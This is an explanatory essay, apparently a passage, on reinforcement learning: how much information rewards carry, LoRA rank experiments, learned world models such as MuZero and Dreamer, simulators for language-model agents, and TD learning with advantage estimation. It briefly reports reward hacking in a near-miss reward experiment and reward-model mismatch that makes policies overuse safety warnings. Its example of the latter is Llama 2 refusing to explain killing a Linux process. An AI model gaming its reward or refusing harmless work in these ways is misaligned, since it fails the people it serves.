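A learner with a pass/fail reward should need many more attempts than one that sees the answer. An unreviewed blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tested this prediction with small networks that had to memorize one number out of *N*. Networks that saw the answer needed two attempts regardless of *N*. Networks with a pass/fail reward needed 19 attempts for *N* = 10, 129 for *N* = 100 and 599 for *N* = 500, close to what random guessing would take.

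The post also tested a reward for getting close to the number. This took 7,004 attempts for *N* = 10 and didn't succeed within 10,000 for the larger sizes, which the post attributes to reward hacking. The finer-grained reward did much worse than a pass-or-fail reward, even though it offered more information in theory. The post's follow-up with language models provides little evidence either way, since only 3 of 120 runs converged.

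*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes a model's original parameters and adds a small trainable part to each weight matrix. This part is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, called the *rank*, limits how much it can store. If rewards carry little information, a very low rank should also be enough to learn from them.

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards provided at most about 320,000 bits. Earlier research found that networks can store around 2 bits per parameter, so even a rank-1 addition, with about 3 million parameters, could store around 6 million bits. As predicted, rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank additions fell behind after enough training, at a point that depended on the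 rank.

This supports the argument but is a loose test, because the addition had room for almost 20 times the maximum information. Morris and colleagues used far smaller ones. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school maths problems, and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at the same number of trainable parameters:

| Trainable parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
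|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each hold 208 bits. The training used four attempts per problem and went through the problems three times, for a total of 90,000 attempts. At a limit of 1 bit per attempt, the rewards could supply at most 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the final change could store. In this case, at least, the information limit was far too high to determine how much the model improved.

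The 13 trained numbers, 208 bits in total, only adjust directions that the method takes from the model's own weights, so they don't contain the ability to do maths by themselves. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All their tasks were in maths. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also imperfect, because reinforcement learning used the model's own responses while supervised fine-tuning used solutions written elsewhere.

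If information determined the rank that training needs, denser rewards should need a higher rank. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, compared three rewards in 54 runs with a small Qwen model: one per response, one per reasoning step, and one per token from a stronger model (*on-policy distillation*). With each, rank 1 did about as well as training the whole model. With one reward per response, for example, rank 1 reached 55.0% accuracy and training the whole model reached 55.3%.

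Gernitis concludes that the prediction is false, but the experiment is too small to settle it. Each run had only 1,600 rollouts, so even the denser rewards may not have filled the smallest addition, and with 100 test problems a difference of 5 percentage points could be chance. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that storage is the only factor. In its runs with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was broadly stable up to rank 32, fell at rank 64, and collapsed at ranks 128 and 256. The information argument doesn't explain why extra room would do harm, so something about the optimization must be responsible. However, these runs used a single random seed.

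Ord suspects that reinforcement learning will produce deep skill in the tasks that developers choose to reward, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs. None of the experiments on adapter size test this hypothesis, because they train and evaluate on the same kind of maths problem.

The limit of about 1 bit per rollout may apply only to policy gradient methods. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model-based learner also trains on what it observes, so it could get much more information from the same rollout, even if the attempt fails.

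## Why did less research go into learning the environment's dynamics?

Researchers had several good reasons to move away from dynamics models, even though such models can learn much more from each rollout. It is less clear how far they actually moved away.

### Evidence for a shift

There seems to be no published count that compares research on dynamics with research on reward. The closest is *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which sorted 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences by topic. Its count of reinforcement learning papers, which combines work on reward with work on dynamics, rose from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. The conferences grew almost as fast, so reinforcement learning's share of all papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

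One label in the count, "world model", is a common name for a learned model of the dynamics. Papers with this label rose from 4 in 2023 to 10 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The label misses most older work because it first appears in the data in 2023, and engineers were already planning with learned dynamics models by 2011. The count also doesn't include any conference that specializes in robotics. So it can't show that research on dynamics shrank, and it hints at a recent rise.

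The evidence for a shift comes more from what researchers say about their field. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) write that a significant portion of modern research tries to extract rewards from various kinds of feedback. They give no figures, though, and people who survey reward models are likely to think the topic important. The two lines of work also overlap. Some methods in their survey train a dynamics model and give the agent a bonus reward wherever the model predicts badly, to encourage exploration.

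*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) counts papers, but its citation analysis covers research on reward models and evaluation metrics, not dynamics. The analysis spans only five years because current reward models became popular only in that period.

Training methods for language models are clearer evidence. GRPO, for example, has no component that predicts an environment. Khanbayov and Kurban note that the number of reinforcement learning papers grew faster in 2024 and 2025. This would fit a second wave of research driven by language models, although they don't test that explanation.

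Meanwhile, work on dynamics continued. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) says that model-based agents had improved significantly in recent years. Most likely, a large new area of research grew up around reward alongside the older one.

### Errors that compound

To look ahead, a planner takes the model's prediction of the next state, feeds it back into the model to get the state after that, and repeats. Each step adds a new error and passes on the old ones, which the dynamics may enlarge or shrink. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on the total. If the error in a single step is never more than Δ, the error after *n* steps is at most

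$$\delta(n)\le\Delta\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}K^i$$

*K* is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. It can be worked out for the environment or for the model, and the smaller of the two applies. Suppose a robot's model is never wrong by more than 1 millimetre in one step:

| *K* | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
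| 0.9 | 1 mm | 6.5 mm | 8.8 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1.0 | 1 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 1 mm | 16 mm | 57 mm | 1,164 mm |

With a *K* of 0.9, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 10 millimetres, however long the rollout. With a *K* of 1.1, the same model may be off by more than a metre after 50 steps. These are worst cases, but errors can reach these limits when the dynamics are linear and not random.

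Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how prediction errors grow in practice. They built artificial systems with a state of three numbers and varied how fast a disturbance died away. In clearly stable systems, the error soon levelled off. It got much worse as the systems approached instability, and in unstable ones it grew too fast to plot. The system affected the error more than the type of model or the training method did.

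This hurts robotics, where many tasks are unstable. A pole balanced on a cart falls unless the controller keeps correcting it, and so does a hovering quadrotor. Lambert and colleagues report that most planners of this kind look only 20 to 30 steps ahead. Another well-known method avoids the problem by keeping its imagined rollouts short, but it then loses much of the long-range prediction a model could provide.

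### Why theory is kinder to learned models

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this bad reputation doesn't match the theory. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how wrong a model can be about a policy's return:

$$|J_{M^*}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)|\le\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P^*(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\big]$$

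The left side is the gap between the policy's true expected return and the return the model predicts. *V*_max is the largest possible return. *P* and *P*\* are the model's and the environment's probabilities for the next state, and the formula adds up the differences between them, averaged over the states and actions the policy actually visits. The term 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, or 100 for a γ of 0.99. If the differences add up to 0.001 on average, the predicted return is off by at most 0.001 × 100 = 10% of *V*_max.

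The limit grows in proportion to the horizon, and Jiang notes that almost no method that learns from single steps does better. When the task is to find a good policy, popular model-free methods often have a limit that grows with the *square* of the horizon, a factor of 10,000 instead of 100. (The factors multiply different kinds of error, so they don't show that a model-free method will do 100 times worse.)

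This is compatible with the table, where errors can grow exponentially, because the table assumes a different kind of error. Its model is slightly wrong at every step, whereas the simulation lemma covers a model that gets the probabilities of transitions wrong. If such a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a wrong transition at each step and is otherwise right, an imagined rollout of 50 steps has at most a 5% chance of containing one. Everything before the first wrong transition could have happened in the real environment.

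Most dynamics models in deep learning fall far short of this. They output a single next state, and developers train them to reduce its distance from the real one. Suppose that on the polished patch half of the robot's moves take it one tile forward and half take it two. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 1.5 tiles, where the robot never stops. This is only half a tile off, but it puts all the probability on an impossible state, so the model error used in the simulation lemma is as large as it can be.

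Jiang suggests that long rollouts usually fail because of this kind of one-step error rather than its accumulation. The note cites a 2017 study by Talvitie in which models that predicted screen images easily produced images that the real system never could. Training on distance is still reasonable where nearby states have similar values, as in linear control problems. The problem may therefore be common training methods rather than learned dynamics in general, but researchers who used those methods still saw their long rollouts fail.

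### Good predictions and poor control

Even a model that predicts well may be little help in choosing actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem *objective mismatch*. An agent of this kind solves two separate problems:

$$\text{Training: }\max_\theta\sum_i\log p_\theta(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\qquad\text{Control: }\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}}\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T}r(s_i,a_i)$$

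A dynamics model is trained to make the recorded next states as probable as possible. A separate step then looks for the actions with the highest reward according to that model. Only the second step uses reward, so if the training data cover a robot's whole room evenly, a model error in a corner the robot never needs to enter counts as much in training as an equal error beside the table where it works.

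The researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal called the half-cheetah. They compared each model's prediction accuracy with the reward a planner earned using it. On data from expert behaviour, better predictions tended to go with higher reward. On data spread across the whole range of states, there was no clear trend.

They also searched for a model that predicts well but controls badly. They started with a cart model that earned the planner a reward of 176, then looked for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the measured accuracy rose slightly. This shows that such models exist, but the comparison across thousands of models is better evidence that the problem arises without a deliberate search.

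One remedy is to weight states near the best route more heavily in training. This helped when there was little data, but it requires knowing the best route in advance, which is what the agent is trying to find. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as often acceptable for an agent with a single task, because the model only has to be accurate where the agent goes. The mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes and the agent has to go elsewhere.

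### Models that predict only what planning needs

A model that doesn't need to predict the whole environment accurately could leave most of it out. A model is *value equivalent* if any sequence of actions, started from the same real state, earns the same total reward in the model as in the environment. It doesn't have to reproduce what the agent would see. A value-equivalent model of the robot's room could leave out the colour of the walls, or represent two tiles as one if the same moves from each always earn the same rewards.

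The best-known agent based on this idea is DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019). One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third estimates the policy and the value from a hidden state. MuZero uses all three to search through possible futures before each move.

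In training, MuZero replays five recorded actions through the model and compares its outputs with what actually happened:

$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r_t^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p_t^k)\right]+c\|\theta\|^2$$

The three terms in brackets are the errors in predicted reward, value and policy. Their targets are *u*, the observed reward; *z*, the final result of the game or an estimate of the later return; and π, the policy produced by the search. The last term keeps the parameters small. No term measures how accurately the model predicts the next screen or board.

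MuZero was not given the rules of the games it played, yet it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was, in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go. Using its learned model, MuZero also played Go as well as a program that searched with the true rules, even when tested with up to 10 seconds of search per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training.

MuZero plans with a learned model, so it is model-based by the definitions used here and counts against the claim that researchers abandoned dynamics. But its model learns only from rewards, values and search results, which supports the claim that researchers came to care more about reward and value.

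Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a model-free version of the network on *Ms. Pac-Man*. It learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. They guess that search gives the policy a better learning signal than the model-free method's noisy, biased value estimates. If so, the learned dynamics helped partly by providing better feedback, though this comparison covers only one game.

Training on reward alone also has drawbacks. Jiang constructs a case where it favours a false model. The first move leads at random to state A or state C. In A, going left earns 1 point and going right earns nothing, and in C the rewards are reversed. An agent that observes its state before moving can always earn the point. The false model replaces A and C with a single state where either move earns half a point.

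The training procedure compares the two models by replaying recorded moves in each and measuring the squared error in the predicted reward. The true model draws A or C at random each time, so its reward differs from the recorded one half the time and its average error is 0.5. The false model always predicts half a point, so its error is 0.25. It scores better even though it makes the best policy look half as good as it is. The board games and Atari games in MuZero's tests involve little or no chance, and its designers left random dynamics for later work.

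Another of Jiang's examples has no randomness, and the only reward comes after the last move. A false model predicts the right reward for every sequence of moves except "always go right", where it predicts 100 points instead of 0. With 20 moves, an agent that chooses left or right at random tries this sequence on average once in 1,048,576 attempts. Until then, the rewards it receives match the model's predictions. A model trained to predict the states themselves would need far fewer attempts. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* also names sparse reward as a cause of objective mismatch.

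### Cheap experience from simulators

A learned model mainly reduces the amount of real experience an agent needs, which matters less when experience is easy to collect. In Go and chess, a few lines of code apply the rules perfectly. In Atari games, the game program is the simulator. R2D2, the best model-free agent before MuZero, trained on 37.5 billion frames in five days. At the console's 60 frames per second, a person would need almost 20 years to play that much.

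MuZero's results fit this explanation. The scores below are medians over 57 Atari games, where 100% is the score of a human tester:

| Amount of experience | Best earlier model-free agent | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion frames or more | 1,921% (R2D2) | 2,041% |
| 200 million frames | 431% (LASER) | 731% |

The model-based agent was only 6% ahead with billions of frames, but 70% ahead with 200 million. The second version of MuZero also revisits old games to compute better training targets, which may explain some of the larger gap.

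For robots, engineers can write a simulator from known physics, as in the half-cheetah and a standard walking task. The simulator is still an imperfect model of the dynamics, but nobody has to learn it from data. Designers still have to specify the reward. In the walking task, they combined points for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for effort. Yu and colleagues write that the environment determines the states, actions and transitions, while the task designer has to craft the reward.

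### Known dynamics in text

In text generation, the dynamics are known exactly, because appending the chosen token gives the next state. Δ in Asadi and colleagues' formula is therefore zero, as is the error after any number of steps, so a simulated response is the same as a real one. Trainers can also go back to any point in a response and generate a different ending, whereas a robot can't return to the moment before it hit the table.

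Developers of RLHF often simplify the problem further. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) explains that the usual setup treats the full response as a single action that earns a single reward. This makes RLHF a *contextual bandit* problem, in which the learner sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward, so there are no dynamics to predict.

A problem can be hard even when its dynamics are known. The rules of Go are known, but programs still have to learn which positions are good. Those rules also determine who won, while nothing comparable settles whether a long answer is helpful, so the main unknown in single-turn RLHF is the reward. In RLVR, a verifier can often check whether an answer is correct, and the harder problem is deciding which of its thousands of tokens to credit.

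This probably explains the focus on reward in language-model research better than compounding errors or objective mismatch do. Chatbot developers had no dynamics to learn, so they didn't try learning them and then give up. However, this explanation applies only to single responses, not to conversations or tasks such as browsing websites.

### The same mismatch in reward models

Objective mismatch also arises with learned rewards. In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person preferred, and test it on comparisons kept out of training. Lambert and Calandra put the best accuracy in practice at 60–75%. The developers then train a policy to get high scores from the reward model. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a different goal from producing a good policy, just as accurate prediction was a different goal from balancing the pole.

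One symptom of the mismatch is that the reward model gives too much credit to phrases that don't help the user, such as safety warnings, and the policy learns to overuse them. A chat version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Lambert and Calandra argue from published examples like this rather than their own experiments, so they can't say how much of this behaviour the mismatch causes.

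RLHF is worse off in one way, because it has no true reward to check against. In the cart experiment, the researchers had the true reward, so they could see it fall from 176 to 98 while the model's accuracy held steady. RLHF developers have to rely on benchmarks and comparisons between chatbots, which often cover only part of what people use the system for, so a similar drop could go unnoticed.

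## When is a learned model of the environment still worth having?

A learned model of the dynamics is most useful when real attempts are slow, costly or dangerous and nobody can write an accurate simulator by hand. The strongest examples are the Dreamer agents, which train their policies on rollouts from a learned model. The agents also learn a reward predictor and a critic, so work on dynamics and work on feedback don't really compete here.

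### Training inside a learned model

Dreamer 3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards.
2. A world model trains on the stored experience. It compresses each observation into a compact state and learns to predict the next compact state from the current one and the action. It also learns to predict the reward and whether the rollout continues, and to reconstruct the original observation.
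3. Starting from stored moments, the policy and the world model generate imagined rollouts of 16 steps. The policy picks the actions, and the model supplies the next states and rewards.
4. The critic learns to predict the return from each imagined state. The policy learns by the REINFORCE policy gradient, with an estimate of the advantage as the weight.

Short imagined rollouts limit compounding errors, but they leave out most of the future. Dreamer 3 uses a γ of 0.997, so if a task gave the same reward at every step forever, the first 16 steps would account for only about 5% of the return, and the critic would have to estimate the rest.

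Dreamer 3 did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. On Atari games, it outperformed MuZero at 200 million frames with a fraction of the compute. Its best-known result is in Minecraft, a video game set in large, randomly generated worlds. To get a diamond, a player has to find or make a chain of 12 items, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Every Dreamer 3 agent trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play, without any human examples, though the researchers had made it easier for the agent to break blocks.

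Unlike MuZero, Dreamer 3 performs well mainly because it learns to reconstruct its observations, rather than because it learns to predict reward and value. Hafner and colleagues found this on 14 tasks by preventing either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping the compact state. Reconstruction likely matters more because every observation gives the model something to learn from, even when the reward is zero.

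A network can also learn different things from reward than from predicting observations. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* uses a simulated jet engine that slowly wears out while dirt builds up and masks the wear. The agent can clean the engine. A network trained on reward alone tracked the dirt but lost track of the wear, while one trained to predict observations recovered the wear better but did not track the dirt. The best method was to train on prediction first, freeze the network and then train a policy on top of it. This earned about as much reward as training on reward alone, so tracking wear better brought no gain on the original task and would help only in a later task that depends on wear.

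### Learning from recordings alone

A half-trained robot can't safely practise for 58 days. To avoid such practice, Dreamer 4, introduced by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learns Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training.

In the first phase, a world model learns to predict compressed video frames from earlier frames and the players' actions. In the second phase, the same network gets new outputs, which learn to imitate the players and predict rewards. The rewards come from the recordings' event logs, which show when a player completed one of 20 tasks. In the third phase, the researchers freeze the shared part of the network and add a critic. They then train the policy in imagined rollouts, with a penalty for moving too far from the behaviour it learned by imitation.

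Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 real games, each 60 minutes long. The researchers describe it as the first agent to do this purely from recorded data. That is only seven successes, and a fixed sequence of prompts guided the agent from one item to the next. The results are firmer for an earlier milestone, the iron pickaxe. Dreamer 4 made one in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent that started from Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, and imitated the same recordings.

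Part of that advantage could come from the network rather than the imagined practice. But the researchers also compared Dreamer 4 before and after the third phase, and the practice improved both its success rates and its speed.

The learned model of Minecraft is far from a complete copy of the game. It remembers only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason. Still, human players completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model.

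Most of what the model learned didn't require recorded actions. With action labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it achieved 85% of the benefit of full labels on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. Ordinary video might therefore teach a model much of the environment's dynamics, although someone would still have to specify which outcomes to reward.

### Agents that use tools and websites

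A language model that runs commands, opens web pages or talks with users faces unknown dynamics again. Practice on live websites is also slow, and some actions, such as deleting an item, can't be undone.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) states that research on language-model agents "has focused almost exclusively on the policy side". That is consistent with a shift away from modeling dynamics, but work on learned environments has started to increase. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) describes a recent rise in learned text environments, after GRPO drew attention to training environments with pass/fail rewards. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes models that generate training data once in advance, models that respond to the agent at every step, and models that keep learning alongside it. *DynaWeb* (2026)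 trains web agents on both imagined rollouts and recorded expert ones, without using the live web.

How faithful these models are depends on the environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict the next observation. It was exactly right 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and 79% of the time in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They then let seven agents attempt tasks inside the learned model and replayed the same actions in the original environment:

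| Environment | Success when acting in the original | Success of actions chosen in the model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 20.1% |

In WebShop the replayed actions succeeded only two thirds as often, mainly because search results vary so much. But at 79% accuracy per step, only about one rollout in ten would match the original exactly for ten steps, so many of the errors must have been harmless, such as a wrong detail about a product the agent didn't want.

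Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, tested whether agents can learn in such a model. Their system, DreamGym, uses a language model that reasons about each action and then predicts the next state and the reward. These are the success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent trained with GRPO:

| Real steps used to train the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
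|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| None | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| 5,000, after practice in the model | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Practice in the model alone worked almost as well as real practice in WebShop and somewhat worse in ALFWorld. It worked better than real practice in WebArena, a set of realistic websites that are hard to reset between attempts, but success there remained rare. (The paper's text puts the WebArena rates above 30%, which contradicts its results.) The last row is the most useful in practice, because a small amount of real experience after practice in the model beat 16 times as much real experience alone.

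DreamGym's model first learned from recorded rollouts, so the system did have real data. Part of the gain comes from generating new task variations rather than from predicting dynamics. DreamGym varies tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, where a pass/fail reward is most informative. Without these variations, WebShop success fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. Because the same model also decides whether an attempt succeeded, its mistakes can lower the fidelity of both the reward and the dynamics.

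The Qwen Team trained a larger simulator on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other software. They used it to generate 4,000 practice environments for a general office assistant, a type of environment the simulator had not been trained on. Practicing in them raised the agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the gain depended on the simulator's specialized training.

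A simulator can also be more useful than the real environment. In a separate test on search tasks, agents trained with a controlled simulation scored 50.3%, and agents trained with a live search engine scored 45.6%. The researchers could instruct the simulator to leave the answer out of the first results, which forced the agent to keep searching. They could also invent a fictional world, so that the agent couldn't answer from memory.

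*Qwen-AgentWorld* was least faithful in search, where it scored 38 out of 100 against real outputs, compared with 68 for software engineering. Faithful dynamics evidently matter less when the goal is to teach a general skill such as searching. But the gains shrank when the simulator lacked a detailed description of the starting state. All these results come from the simulator's own developers.

### How reward errors and dynamics errors add up

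An agent that trains in imagination can go wrong because its model predicts the wrong state or because it predicts the wrong reward. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend Asadi and colleagues' analysis of compounding error to separate the two. Their Lemma 1 limits the gap between a policy's true return and its return in the learned model:

$$|J-\hat J|\le w_{\text{rew}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}+w_{\text{dyn}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

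$$w_{\text{rew}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\qquad w_{\text{dyn}}=w_{\text{rew}}\cdot\frac{(1+L_\pi)\,\gamma L_r}{1-(1+L_\pi)\,\gamma L_f}$$

ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest errors the model can make in one step, in the reward and in the next state, and *w*_rew and *w*_dyn are the weights on these errors. *L_f*, *L_r* and *L_π* are *Lipschitz constants* for the dynamics, reward and policy. A Lipschitz constant is the most that an output can change per unit of change in the input. An *L_π* of 0, for instance, means that the policy takes the same action in every state.

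With a γ of 0.9, constants of 1 for the dynamics and reward, and 0 for the policy, the limit is 10ε_rew + 90ε_dyn. The 10 comes from making the same reward error at every step, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Dynamics errors accumulate, so after *t* steps the imagined state may be off by *t* times ε_dyn, and the reward received there by as much. With discounting, these reward errors add up to ε_dyn times 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 3 + … = 90.

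This doesn't mean that dynamics errors are nine times as important, because one error is a distance between states and the other is a number of reward points. The weight on dynamics error is also very sensitive to the constants:

| *L_f* | *L_π* | Weight on reward error | Weight on dynamics error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 990 |
| 1 | 0.12 | No limit | No limit |

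The lemma applies only if γ*L_f*(1 + *L_π*) is below 1, and in the last row it is just above 1. A policy that reacts even slightly to the state can therefore make the limit enormous or remove it.

Timor and colleagues checked the lemma in 525 small artificial problems without randomness. It held in all of them, but the limit was about 65 times the actual gap at the pooled median. In a few cases the gap came within 0.1% of the limit, so a tighter limit would need extra assumptions about the problem.

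### Dividing a budget between dynamics and reward

Separate error terms make it possible to ask how much data of each kind to buy. A dynamics sample records what state followed an action, while a reward sample records how good the action was, which may require a person's judgement. Theorem 1 assumes that each error falls as a power of the number of samples, with ε_dyn proportional to *N*_dyn^−α and ε_rew proportional to *N*_rew^−β. The limit in Lemma 1 is then smallest when

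$$\frac{N_{\text{dyn}}}{N_{\text{rew}}}=\frac{\alpha\,w_{\text{dyn}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\,/\,c_{\text{dyn}}}{\beta\,w_{\text{rew}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}\,/\,c_{\text{rew}}}$$

where *c*_rew and *c*_dyn are the costs of one sample and the weights *w* are those in Lemma 1. At this point, an extra dollar reduces the limit equally whether it buys dynamics or reward data. The errors on the right depend on the split themselves, so the formula has to be solved rather than just read off.

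Suppose both errors start at the same level and are proportional to 1/*N*, with the constants that gave weights of 10 and 90. The best ratio of dynamics samples to reward samples is then 3 × √(*c*_rew/*c*_dyn). If the two kinds of sample cost the same, the ratio is 3 to 1, and reward samples take up 25% of the budget. If a reward sample costs 100 times as much as a dynamics sample, the ratio rises to 30 to 1, but reward samples take up 77% of the budget.

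A shorter horizon shifts the split towards reward, because dynamics errors have less time to accumulate. With γ = 0.5 and equal costs, the best ratio in this example falls from 3 to 1.

Errors in learned dynamics and learned rewards may also fall at very different rates as data increases. In an artificial control task, Timor and colleagues found that error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.11 for dynamics and 0.96 for reward. At those rates, halving the dynamics error would take about 500 times as much data, while halving the reward error would take about twice as much. They suggest the rates differ because a reward is one number and a state is made up of many. But in another set of their test problems, both exponents were close to 1.

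In those same problems, the formula's ratio of dynamics samples to reward samples was about 2,000 times too high at the median, because the Lipschitz constants describe the worst case. In a few simpler problems, the researchers replaced the constants with direct measurements of how much each error changed the policy's value, and the ratio was then within about 5% of the correct one at the median. Such measurements may be impractical for large models, so the theorem is more useful for predicting which way the split should shift than for calculating the split itself.

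## How do value and advantage estimates make up for sparse reward?

A chess player who loses a queen on move 20 can tell before checkmate that the move was bad. A critic can provide the same kind of early signal in reinforcement learning. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, with no discounting, the value of a state is the probability of success from there. The change in this probability from one state to the next shows whether the action in between helped.

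Suppose an attempt consists of three actions and succeeds. The critic estimates the chance of success at 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first action and 0.4 after the second. The first action raised the estimate by 0.3, the second lowered it by 0.4, and the third raised it by 0.6, to 1, when the attempt succeeded. These changes give each action its own feedback, even though the reward came only once.

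These changes add up to 0.5, which is the final reward minus the first estimate. The critic's estimates in between always cancel, so they affect only how this total is divided among the actions. If the attempt had failed, the third change would have been −0.4, but the first action would still have received +0.3. GRPO would instead have given all three actions the same negative weight.

### Temporal-difference learning

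A critic learns its estimates from a consistency rule called the *Bellman equation*:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

The value of a state equals the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the next state *s*′, averaged over the policy's actions and the environment's responses. On a single step, the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, measures how far the estimates are from this rule:

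$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The value after the end of a rollout is zero. With γ = 1, the three changes in the example are TD errors: 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, then 0 + 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, then 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

To train the critic, the learner adds a small fraction of the error δ_*t* to *V*(*s_t*). To train the policy, it can use δ_*t* as the weight in the policy gradient. If the critic's values are exact, δ_*t* equals the action's advantage on average, because the average of *r_t* + γ*V*(*s*_{*t*+1}) after an action is its *Q*-value.

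A critic could instead train on the return that followed each state, which is called the Monte Carlo method. That return depends on everything that happened later, including luck. TD learning trains the estimate for one state on the estimate for the next, which is called *bootstrapping*. If the critic has learned from many visits that a state leads to success 40% of the time, then when a new attempt reaches that state, the critic can train on the 40% instead of on whether this attempt happened to succeed.

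Bootstrapping also spreads reward slowly to earlier steps. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the learner repeatedly goes through the recorded steps of one successful attempt at the ten-step lock, in order. The first pass changes only the estimate for the tenth step, since all earlier TD errors are zero. The second pass also changes the estimate for the ninth, and the estimate for the first step doesn't change until the tenth pass.

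### Generalized advantage estimation

A learner can shorten this chain by adding up several TD errors. The γ-discounted sum of the next *k* errors equals the discounted rewards of the next *k* steps, plus the discounted value estimate of the state after them, minus *V*(*s_t*). This sum depends mostly on the critic when *k* is small and mostly on the rewards received when *k* is large.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, avoid choosing a single *k*. They average the estimates for every *k*, giving each one λ times the weight of the one before, with λ between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to

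$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The estimate is just the next TD error when λ = 0, and the actual return minus *V*(*s_t*) when λ = 1. With λ = 0.5 and no discount, the second action in the example gets −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, and the first gets 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.25.

| λ | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
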